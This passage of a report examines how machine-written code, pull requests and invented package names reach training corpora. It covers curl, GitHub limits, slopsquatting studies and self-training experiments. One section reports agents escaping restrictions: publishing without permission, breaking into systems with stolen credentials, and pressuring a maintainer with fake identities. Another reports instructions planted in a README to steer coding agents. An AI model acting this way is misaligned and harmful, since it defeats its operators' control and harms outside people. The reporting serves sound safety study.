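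The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar problem with security reports. Since 2019 the project had paid people who found real flaws. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026. The conference page for Stenberg's talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, attributes the decision to AI-generated reports, which had pushed the ratio of useful reports to noise below one in twenty. Some of these reports described flaws in functions that did not exist.

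Stenberg first tried milder measures, according to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software. Banned users could return the next day under new names. He also added a form that required people to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Corpus builders who rely on such declarations to find machine-written text should expect the same, at least where a declaration counts against the author. Stenberg blames people more than AI, and Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, passes on a report that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that led to corrections.

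### Limits on contributions

For most of its history, GitHub gave maintainers few ways to control how many pull requests they received. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026), in February 2026 GitHub let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, in June it let them cap how many any one outsider could have open, and later it let them restrict who can open issues. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) describes an August extension that lets an organisation apply the cap to all its repositories at once.

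An outsider who reaches a repository's limit on open pull requests has to close one or get one merged before opening another. An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and they can set the limit anywhere from 1 to 1,000. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told the other developers of GRASS, a mapping program, that he had set the project's limit at 20 to avoid hindering regular contributors.

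GitHub quotes several maintainers who like the cap. One at AutoGPT, an agent project, wants to review pull requests again now that nobody can open five or ten poor ones at a time. The OpenClaw project had received so many poor pull requests that it built its own bots to fight the spam. IT Brief New Zealand reports that one maintainer, in discussions with GitHub, asked how much time to spend on something the sender had spent no time on.

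The cap applies to each repository separately, so with a limit of 20, one account could still have 10,000 pull requests open across 500 projects. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that work across repositories.

### What acceptance rates measure

Several teams have measured how often maintainers merge agents' pull requests. They all started from the AIDev data set, whose curated part covers repositories with more than 100 stars, but they selected from it differently. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counts every pull request in the curated part, including those still open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) keeps closed pull requests in permissively licensed projects if somebody other than the pull request's creator reviewed or commented on it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps pull requests with a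 human comment in repositories with at least 500 stars. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) uses closed pull requests in Python projects and adds newer ones up to November 2025.

| Agent | *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (33,596) | *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (7,156) | Peralta and colleagues (9,799) | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues (9,428) |
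|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 71.0% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% | 61.0% | 75.8% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 53.6% | 37.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 58.7% | 69.4% |

The results depend too much on the selection to rank agents reliably. They also do not measure how maintainers treat strangers. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, while the other three agents work under the name of the developer who started them, who may well be a maintainer. Only 39.7% of the pull requests in the curated data drew a review or comment from any other account. In many cases, a maintainer was probably merging her own work. The acceptance rate for unsolicited proposals is likely to be much lower, but none of these studies measures it separately.

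*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones in the same popular repositories. In one of those studies, the gap remained when researchers compared Claude Code's pull requests with others by the same authors in the same projects. However, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often or less often.

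A corpus builder might label merged code as good and rejected code as bad. Peralta and colleagues tested a similar assumption by reading 717 pull requests and their discussions. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% had clearly failed, for instance because tests broke or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected because of circumstances such as duplication, inactivity or a better alternative, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. A filter that discards every rejected pull request therefore loses some sound code.

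Merged pull requests are the greater worry for a corpus. Of the 364 that the team read, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. The same was true of 165 of the 167 from Codex. The record looks the same whether a reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing to correct or merged it unread.

### Merged code and rejected text

Once a maintainer merges a pull request, its code becomes part of the project's files. A corpus builder who collects the repository gets that code even if she excludes pull requests, and nothing in the file marks it as an agent's work.

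The conversation around a pull request is a separate kind of training data from the code. The AIDev figures give a rough idea of how many agent pull requests would be removed by The Stack v2's rule against those opened by bots. Devin's account name ends in "[bot]", which the StarCoder list recognises. If the list also caught Copilot's account, the rule would remove the 4,734 merged pull requests from those two agents but keep 19,280 from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, about 80% of the merged total. The rules on comments and busy repositories would then remove some of these.

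Rejected pull requests do not reach the project's files, but the discussion usually stays on GitHub and the code may stay in the contributor's fork. GitHub plans to let maintainers archive unwanted pull requests, which hides them from the main list without deleting them, partly because some organisations are not allowed to destroy such records. Neither version of The Stack would include the rejected text, but a dataset that collects pull requests without requiring approval would. A general web crawl could also collect a blog post like the one about matplotlib, which rules about pull requests would not cover.

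### Agents that published without permission

In the cases described so far, someone usually wanted the material online, or at least let an agent produce it. In the 2026 incidents, however, the people running the agents had not authorised the publication.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company was testing internally on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The model got past restrictions on outside access and opened one. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request and, after this and other incidents, suspended internal use of the model.

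By then other contestants had seen the closed pull request. Six successive record entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. One developer's model had picked up an idea from another's by reading a public page, without any training. A filter that keeps only approved pull requests would remove the original, but the entries built on it could still enter a corpus. The unauthorised contribution was also good, so its quality would be no grounds for filtering it out.

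Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more harmful case. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI as part of a simulated attack. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated defences removed it after about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

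Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Early in the run the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic considers the incident closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its model's values, though it also writes that the model's conduct fell short of what the company wants. It has asked METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the case.

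The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a third case in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in late July. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

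AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' usual filters against misuse. Some of the prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, and it cannot tell how far the agent understood that the people were real. The result still shows that an agent can put sustained pressure on a maintainer, whose judgement is the main check on whether a pull request is merged. AISI notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

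All this adds almost nothing to training data. Agents would have to publish 24 packages a day, each online for an hour, for a crawler to find one on average, by the earlier formula. Accounts of the incidents may stay online much longer. Anthropic, for example, said it would publish a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Claude built the package, and a web crawler could copy that as easily as any other page.

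### No trace in a training corpus so far

None of these studies and incident reports traces any of the material into a training corpus. The open corpora were collected too early to contain the newest cases. The Stack v2 stops in September 2023, before the surge in fake stars, and Hugging Face finished collecting The Stack v3 in August 2025, before Amazon's discovery and all the incidents of 2026. Developers of closed models may have collected later material, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

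The repositories in the 2024 fake-star campaigns are the best candidates for a search of The Stack v3. Of the 18,617 repositories, 1,783 were still online when He and colleagues checked, and many were ordinary projects that GitHub had no obvious reason to delete. Comparing them with the dataset would show how many it included, and whether bought stars led the procedure to keep their files over others.

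### If agents sustained themselves

Every operation described so far depended on people who paid for it or could stop it. A self-sustaining population of agents would pay for its own computing and keep publishing with nobody in charge. None of the incidents involved such a population, though some of the abilities it would need have appeared separately. The npm packages copied themselves without any intelligence. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and other material on GitHub with instructions for reusing them, and later agents did so. But during the PyPI run, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get a little money and all of them failed.

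Packages published by agents could matter more than today's spam without being more numerous. Amazon's researchers could recognise the token packages by their copied code, predictable names and circular dependencies. If 150,000 packages fall into groups of 1,000 near copies, a dataset builder who keeps one from each group is left with 150. Removing near copies would not shrink a collection of programs that differed in substance, and some of those programs might be good enough to pass a quality filter.

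Such a population would also be harder to remove. Token farmers have no reason to continue once the token stops paying, and AISI ended its incident within about an hour of discovery by shutting down the runs. But agents that nobody could switch off might replace each repository that GitHub deleted. Each copy would be short-lived, but a crawler would find some version of the material whenever it visited. Maintainers who rejected a proposal could also receive it again from a new account, much as people Stenberg had banned came back under new accounts.

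The publisher's intent would have the most effect on what the material looked like. The token farmers wanted money, and the agents in the 2026 tests were trying to finish a task. Nothing suggests that any of them meant to change a future model, so whatever entered a corpus from them would be accidental pollution. An agent in AISI's tests came closest to attempting such influence when it planted instructions for other AI systems to read, but it was targeting systems already in use. Agents that did want to shape their successors would do better to publish useful, well-documented programs that people chose to copy than to publish spam. Counts of junk packages and rejected pull requests would not reveal those agents.

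## Package names that models invent, and how they spread

Unlike the token-farming packages on npm, a malicious package has to be installed to serve its purpose, so an attacker needs a name that programmers or their agents will request. When writing code, language models sometimes mistakenly generate instructions to install packages that do not exist. A stranger can then register the unused name and publish something under it, which is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

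An invented package name differs from most mistakes in machine-written code because someone can later register a package under that name. Code that used to stop with an error will then install whatever that person has uploaded.

### How a model arrives at a false name

A model writes a package name one token at a time, like any other text, predicting each token from the text so far. It does not check the registry unless it has a tool for that. The name of a popular package appears in the training data thousands of times, so the model usually gets it right. For a less common task, the parts of the name may appear in the training data far more often than the whole.

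JavaScript programmers use a program called jscodeshift to rewrite old code automatically, and a separate package called react-codemod contains such rewrites for React, a library for building web pages. A model that blends the two names gets react-codeshift, which follows npm's naming conventions. Nobody had published a package under that name until January 2026.

In Python, the name a programmer installs often differs from the name she uses in her code. For example, she installs PyYAML but writes "import yaml". A model that turns an import line into an install command may therefore use the wrong package name, even though the rest of its code is correct.

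### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) is the reference point for later work. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript, and the models produced 576,000 code samples. Half the tasks came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

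Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, so the team also showed each sample to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. They then asked the model separately which packages the original task needed. They compared all the answers with complete lists of the names on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

The models recommended 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, and these had 205,474 distinct names. The rate of invented packages averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The 19.7% figure therefore mostly describes open models from 2023 and early 2024. It also includes names that the models gave when asked for a list, many of which a user would never have seen in the code.

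Someone who registers an invented package name benefits only if models produce that name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, using four of the models. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. If 1,000 people a month ask a question that always leads to the same false name, and 2% of them install it without checking, whoever registers that name gets 20 installations a month. But the registrant also has to know which model the victims use, since 81% of the distinct names were each produced by only one model.

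The team also tested several simple explanations for the invented Python names, and none of them accounted for many:

- Packages that had once existed and later disappeared from PyPI made up only 133 of 76,489 names.
- Small spelling slips were uncommon. Only 13.4% of the names were within two character changes of a real package, while 48.6% needed six or more.
- Confusion between languages explained somewhat more, as 8.7% of the names were real packages on npm.

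Random choice during generation was not the main cause either. Models invented names much more often at very random settings, but restricting them to their most likely tokens did not lower the rate, apparently because the false name was in many cases the most likely one. All 16 models did worse on subjects that had become popular in the previous year, which they had seen less of in training. Spracklen and colleagues still call the underlying cause an open question.

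### Newer measurements

Later studies have found that the rate depends a good deal on how researchers count. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. In Python, 24.7% of the recommended names were false. The figure would have been 32.3% if the team had counted standard library modules, such as "os" and "math", as false. These modules come with the language, so they are not on PyPI, and a simple comparison with the registry counts them as inventions.

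Djire and colleagues conclude that previous work overstated the rate of invented Python package names by up to 9.4 percentage points, but they base this figure on their own experiments and did not recount earlier data. A replication of the 2024 study, discussed next, looked for standard-library names among its suspected inventions and found none, so the 2024 study may not have counted such names as inventions.

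Their 24.7% figure is also a poor guide to any particular model's rate. One of the smallest, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, supplied 29% of all the Python names and 42% of the false ones, because it gave long lists and was often wrong. The three best models had rates between 12% and 13%.

Commercial models do considerably better. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the 2024 study's prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. About six months later, he checked every suspicious package name against the live registries twice, using two methods.

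| Model | False names as a share of packages mentioned | Share of answers with a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, which explains its low figure in the last column.

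The range is close to that of the commercial models of 2024, so two years of progress in coding seem to have done little to stop models from inventing package names when they work from memory. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines in the code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models to list packages. The best open models no longer trail commercial ones by a wide margin, since DeepSeek V3.2 is open and falls within this range. All five models now invent names more often for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result.

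The first versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. The live check lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, mainly because many names counted as invented came from correct import lines in which the import name differs from the package name, as with PyYAML, which is imported as `yaml`. Other studies that rely on a fixed list of packages may have errors of a similar size.

Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names, 104 of which came from all five models. These shared names are the most useful to an attacker, who can reach the customers of several companies by registering one package. They also look more like real names than most of the 2024 inventions did, since 54 of the 104 are one character away from an existing package name. Churilov suggests two explanations. The first is that companies train on much the same public text, including tutorials that refer to packages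 by informal names. The second is that models extend naming conventions to places where they do not apply. If the first explanation is right, models learned some of these names from human mistakes rather than inventing them.

### When an agent can look the name up

A coding agent with internet access could check whether a package exists. None of the three studies above measures this for current agents, and Churilov leaves agents out because looking things up could remove the problem. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* considers coding agents and a separate server that validates names for them. The most detailed figures, however, are for repository names.

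Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied how models respond when a user asks for a copy of a GitHub project but gives only its name. The model has to supply the owner's account name, which is part of the project's full address. Six models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of queries for ten popular projects from 2025, but in only 0.9% of queries for five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018. The few recent projects that a model got right had appeared before that model's training data ended.

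The team then tried the same kind of request in Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can search the web. When the agent searched first, 93.4% of the addresses were correct, but when it didn't, 99.1% were wrong. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address, and whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever searched when told to "clone" a project, but it searched in most runs when asked to print the clone command. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite.

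These percentages do not apply to packages, because an obscure account name is much harder to guess than a package name, but searching probably has a similar effect. If so, an agent's rate of false names would depend more on how often it checks them than on what its model has memorized, and a single average for "agents" would hide most of the variation.

A search also does not help much once an attacker has registered the false name. Spira and colleagues registered the most common wrong address for one project. Depending on the coding assistant, it fetched their copy instead of the original in 7 to 20 of 20 test runs.

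### Methods that reduce invented names

Developers can also try to stop a model from producing false names. Spracklen and colleagues tested three methods on two open models. Retrieval adds a few relevant real package names to the prompt. In self-checking, the model labels its own suggestions as real or false and tries again if it labels one false. For fine-tuning, the team trained the models further on about 560,000 package recommendations from the main experiment, after removing the false names.

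| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning was by far the best way to reduce invented package names, but it made the models worse at writing code. On a standard set of short programming problems, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because the model tended to accept any package name as valid.

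Djire and colleagues found that retrieval can also raise the rate of invented package names. Averaged over their eight models, it cut the rate from 22.2% to 11.5% in Python, from 35.1% to 11.7% in Ruby and from 38.2% to 13.3% in Rust, but raised it from 23.4% to 36.1% in JavaScript, where seven of the eight models did worse. The team suspects that the npm index, or the way the system searched it, caused the increase. The least demanding change they tried, always taking the most likely token, lowered the overall average from 29.7% to 25.6%.

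They also tested prompts that told the model to install and use a package that did not exist. With these prompts, the Python rate for Mistral 7B, the best model under normal conditions, rose from 12.4% to 65.6%. This partly measures how well the model follows instructions, since the user named the false package. The result is still relevant to agents, which read instructions from other people's files and may find a false name there.

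*PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names while the model is generating them, and *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) proposes changing the trained model. As Spracklen and colleagues pointed out, an attacker can register an invented name, and any method that treats the registry as the list of valid names would then accept it.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names that small local models produced in its tests already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. An existence check would miss these names, so the paper's detector adds a second check. Using the detector with retries and a fallback model resulted in code without wrong names for 76% of 300 prompts.

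### Two names that spread

The best-known early case is the invented package name huggingface-cli. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado found it by putting 2,500 programming questions to several models and noting which false names they repeated. Hugging Face has a real command-line tool, but users install it as an optional part of another package. In January 2024 Lanyado published a harmless package under the false name, and people and machines downloaded it about 30,000 times over the next three months. He also found the wrong install command in the instructions for an Alibaba research project.

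Registries also count downloads by automatic scanners and mirrors, but these usually add only 60 to 100 for each new version of an npm package, and a similar number on PyPI would be a tiny part of 30,000. The count does not show how many of the other downloads came from a model's advice, because downloads by people following Alibaba's instructions would look the same. Once a false name is in documentation, people can spread it without a model.

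The history of react-codeshift is better documented. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traces the name to a commit of 17 October 2025 in the public repository wshobson/agents. The commit added 47 "skills", text files with instructions for a coding agent on how to do a particular kind of job. A language model had written them, and apparently nobody had reviewed them. At least two included instructions to run react-codeshift through npx, a program that comes with npm. If the user does not have the requested package, npx offers to download it and then runs it.

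About 100 forks kept the files in their original location, one user copied them into more than 30 of his own repositories, and somebody translated them into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. He found no well-known projects among them.

Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from scanners and mirrors, and then between one and four a day. Downloads of such packages normally fall to zero after the first day, so he concludes that agents were following the skills. That is plausible, but the downloads could also have come from a person typing the command or a server running an old script. There were also only 12 downloads in the five days after the first.

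The case shows that a false name can multiply without further help from a model. Ordinary copying turned one machine-written mistake into 237, and none of the copiers seems to have noticed in three months that the command could not work. Programmers can store a skill for a long time without using it, so they may not test it as they test code by running it.

### Did a model really invent the name?

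Registering a malicious package with a plausible name is slopsquatting only if a model produced the name before anybody registered it and the registrant chose it for that reason. Outsiders usually can't check the second condition.

In earlier research, described in *npx Confusion*, Eriksen searched the documentation and scripts of npm packages for commands that named unregistered packages. He and his colleagues claimed 128 such names, which were downloaded 121,539 times in about seven months. Three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. The most downloaded was openapi-generator-cli, which is the name of a real package without its publisher's prefix, "@openapitools/".

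Nothing in his account suggests that models invented these names. Programmers can easily leave out a prefix or confuse a package's name with the command it provides. The 128 names averaged 3,903 downloads a week, compared with about a dozen for react-codeshift, so ordinary human errors can be far more useful to an attacker than a model's inventions. Models may learn such errors from the documentation and repeat them, and a researcher who sees only the model's answer would count them as hallucinations.

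The test gives mixed results for the other cases. Lanyado saw models recommend huggingface-cli before he registered it, so that case clearly qualifies, although he meant no harm. For react-codeshift, the evidence is the machine-written commit in which the name first appeared. Eriksen did not get a model to produce the name again, but no other explanation seems more likely than his.

Churilov provides the only systematic evidence on what strangers do with package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names in his study, 25 (1.1%) had gained a package within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some registrants may have been researchers or people protecting a name. Models produced these names before anyone registered them, but it is unknown whether any registrant got the name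 from a model.

At the end of April 2026, he accidentally made public the list of 104 names that all five models shared. Over the next six months, strangers registered one of those names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The leak did not set off a rush of registrations, but the groups were small, and the study could only have detected a rise to about 10% or more.

The models also relied on another 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed. It is unclear whether the models invented these names independently or learned them from pages written while the malicious packages were online.

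The finding in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the wrong names already exist measures something different from Churilov's 1.1%. Churilov counts only names that were free when the model produced them, and 1.1% is the share that somebody took later. The *Names Can Hurt* figure includes old, poor-quality packages that a small model recommended by mistake. Neither figure is evidence that attackers have already claimed half of the names models invent.

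Registries also block some of these names. npm refused to let Eriksen claim several because they were too similar to existing packages. Churilov sent his earlier list to PyPI's security team, who replied that outsiders could register 41 of its more than 100 Python names. The security company Socket considered 12 of the 18 npm names available.

### How a false name could reach a training set

So far the danger has been to people who install packages. An invented name might also affect the next generation of code models, through other people's code, the registered package itself, or installations during training.

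Invented names reach training data most directly through other people's code. A corpus builder who collects a public repository containing "npx react-codeshift" also collects the command. The Stack v3's rules on forks and near-duplicates would reduce 237 repositories to a handful of files. But its crawl ended two months before the commit, so only later corpora can contain the name from this source. A builder could check every install command against the registry, but react-codeshift would pass after 14 January 2026.

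Someone who registers a package under an invented name can also publish source code on GitHub and write documentation that presents the package as an established tool. The Stack v2 favored popular libraries, so it would probably have missed the documentation of an obscure package, but a general web crawl does not favor them.

Some of this documentation may be written for agents rather than people. Spira and colleagues put instructions for the agent into the introductory file of their test repository. The whole attack, from the wrong address to the planted action, succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the coding assistant. They targeted systems already in use, but a page that persuades an agent that a package is the right choice would also be a convincing training example if a crawler collected it.

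Churilov describes a later method by Spracklen and others that trains a model to forget false package names and uses the registry to identify them. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the registry lists it as valid, so the training leaves the name alone or reinforces it. Churilov's 1.1% is a first estimate of how often this could happen.

Installations during training can reinforce an invented package name without any text entering a corpus. If an agent in reinforcement learning tries to install a package that does not exist, the installation fails and the agent has to find another way. But if somebody has registered the name and uploaded a working imitation of the expected tool, the installation succeeds, the tests may pass, and training makes the agent more likely to request that name again. No such case appears in the developers' accounts described earlier.

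### The proposed loop

These routes suggest a feedback loop in which a model invents a package name, people and agents copy it into public code, and a later model trains on that code and produces the name more often. A simple calculation shows that this loop alone isn't enough to make the name spread.

Let p be the chance that today's model gives the false name for a certain task, and let m be the share of new code for that task that models write. Some users notice the mistake, so let s be the share of false names that are still there when a crawler arrives. Finally, let c be the number of copies that such a piece of code leaves in the corpus, compared with an ordinary piece of code for the same task. As long as the false name is rare, its share of the new training examples is about

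p × m × s × c

If the next model uses the name as often as its training examples do, the chance of using it is multiplied by m × s × c with each generation. The name becomes more common only if this product is greater than 1, and rarer if it is less than 1. Suppose models write half of the code and users correct nine out of ten false names. Then m × s is 0.05, so the false version has to leave more than 20 times as many copies as ordinary code for the name to become more common.

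Users normally correct a false package name quickly, because the installation fails. Slopsquatting raises s because the installation then succeeds. Skills and documentation also raise s, since nobody has to run them. Copying raises c, as with react-codeshift, while removing near-duplicates lowers it. The danger is therefore greatest when the task is unusual and little correct code exists for it, the false name appears in many differently worded files, and somebody has registered a working package under that name.

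The calculation leaves out the fact that models often give their most likely answer nearly every time, instead of matching the proportions in the training data. A false name that makes up 60% of the examples for a task might then appear in almost all answers, and one that makes up 10% might disappear. Old, correct code written before the first model would also remain in the corpus and limit the false name's spread.

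None of these studies tests the loop by training a model on code with false names and measuring whether it repeats them more often. The fine-tuning experiment by Spracklen and colleagues comes closest. They trained two models on recommendations that models had produced, with the false names removed, and the rate of invented names fell sharply. This shows that further training can change how often a model invents names, but not what would have happened with the false names left in, because the team did not train a comparison model on the unfiltered answers. That comparison would take fairly little extra work, since the data already exist.

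The overlap between companies' models is weaker evidence. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini invented 1,005 names between them, and both models produced 344 of these. Training on the same polluted code could have caused this, but so could similar naming habits, and Churilov says he cannot tell which.

Researchers could also follow a single name through successive models. They could ask models whose training data end before October 2025 how to update an old React project, ask later models the same question, and count how often react-codeshift appears in the answers. The results would need careful interpretation, because a later model might have learned the name from the 237 repositories or from Eriksen's article and the reports about it, which repeat the name many times while warning against it.

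## What repeated training on machine-written code does to coding ability

A model that learns from other models' code might also become a worse programmer in general. This is harder to notice than an invented package name, which anyone can check against a registry. Researchers use the term model collapse for the loss of quality and variety when each model in a series trains on the output of earlier ones.

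Definitions of model collapse differ on how much worse a model must get. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists definitions from a review that found eight. Under the strictest, any increase in error over a model trained on real data alone counts as collapse. Under the most familiar, the error has to grow catastrophically. Another covers only rare cases. By that standard, a code model that still sorts lists correctly but can no longer handle dates before 1970 may have collapsed, even if its average score has barely changed.

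*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) follows Shumailov and colleagues, who first formalised the idea, in tracing the decline to three kinds of error. The training sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. If one program in 10,000 uses a certain technique, a finite sample of 5,000 programs has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A model trained on such a sample will probably use the technique less, and its successor will train on even fewer examples.

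### What an acceptance rule changes

Suppose a developer has a model write programs and trains the next model on all of them, whether or not they work. Training teaches the next model to give each program for a given task with the same probability as the first model. If it reproduced these probabilities perfectly, it would be exactly as good at coding as the first. In practice, training adds small errors, and nothing in the procedure removes them.

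The developer can instead keep only some of the programs. An acceptance rule is the test that decides which ones, and r(x,c) is the chance that it accepts program c for task x. The next model then imitates the accepted programs, whose distribution Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, write as

p(c|x) × r(x,c) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the share of the model's programs for that task that the rule accepts. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

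How much this helps depends on the rule's mistakes. Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs, 40% of them correct. A compile check only establishes that a program is grammatically valid, so assume it accepts every correct program and 80% of the wrong ones. Unit tests run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Assume they accept 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and that a lenient reviewer accepts 90% of both.

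| Rule | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Correct share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| Compile check | 4,000 | 4,800 | 45% |
| Unit tests | 3,800 | 1,200 | 76% |
| Lenient reviewer | 3,600 | 5,400 | 40% |

The lenient reviewer throws away 1,000 programs without changing the distribution of the training data. In the formula, r is 0.9 for every program, so Z is also 0.9 and the two cancel. Song and colleagues prove more generally that if a model reviews its own code and gives the same score to everything it tends to write, training on the accepted programs is identical to training on all of them.

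They also prove that a model's reviews are safe as long as they stay close to an outside reviewer's. If the two reviewers' acceptance probabilities never differ by more than 0.05, and the outside reviewer accepts at least half of what the model writes for each task, then by their formula at most about 11% of the training distribution would differ. It is difficult to keep the two close while the model changes.

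Filtering with unit tests can also stop having an effect. The first training set contains only programs that passed the tests, so tests that always give the same verdict on the same program would pass them all again. A model that reproduced this set perfectly would have none of its programs rejected, although 24% of them would still be wrong. From the second round on, fixed tests can only catch errors that training has newly introduced.

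### Five rounds of self-training

Song and colleagues tried the loop on four open code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, an acceptance rule selected 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. They compared training without selection to four rules:

- The compile check accepted any program that Python could compile.
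- The length rule rejected very short or repetitive programs.
- The perplexity rule kept the quarter of 20,000 programs with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model.
- For self-scoring, the team compared how likely the model was to label each program "good" or "bad", and kept the best-scoring quarter.

Perplexity and self-scoring depend on the model under training, while the compile check and the length rule do not.

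The main tests were HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the two sets of short Python problems in the EvalPlus benchmark. Each score below is the share of problems solved on the first attempt, before training or after the fifth round.

| Model | Test | Start | No selection | Compile check | Length rule | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | HumanEval+ | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
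| StarCoder2-3B | HumanEval+ | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | HumanEval+ | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Code Llama 7B | HumanEval+ | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B | MBPP+ | 0.294 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| StarCoder2-3B | MBPP+ | 0.492 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | MBPP+ | 0.582 | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
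| Code Llama 7B | MBPP+ | 0.388 | 0.214 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.148 |

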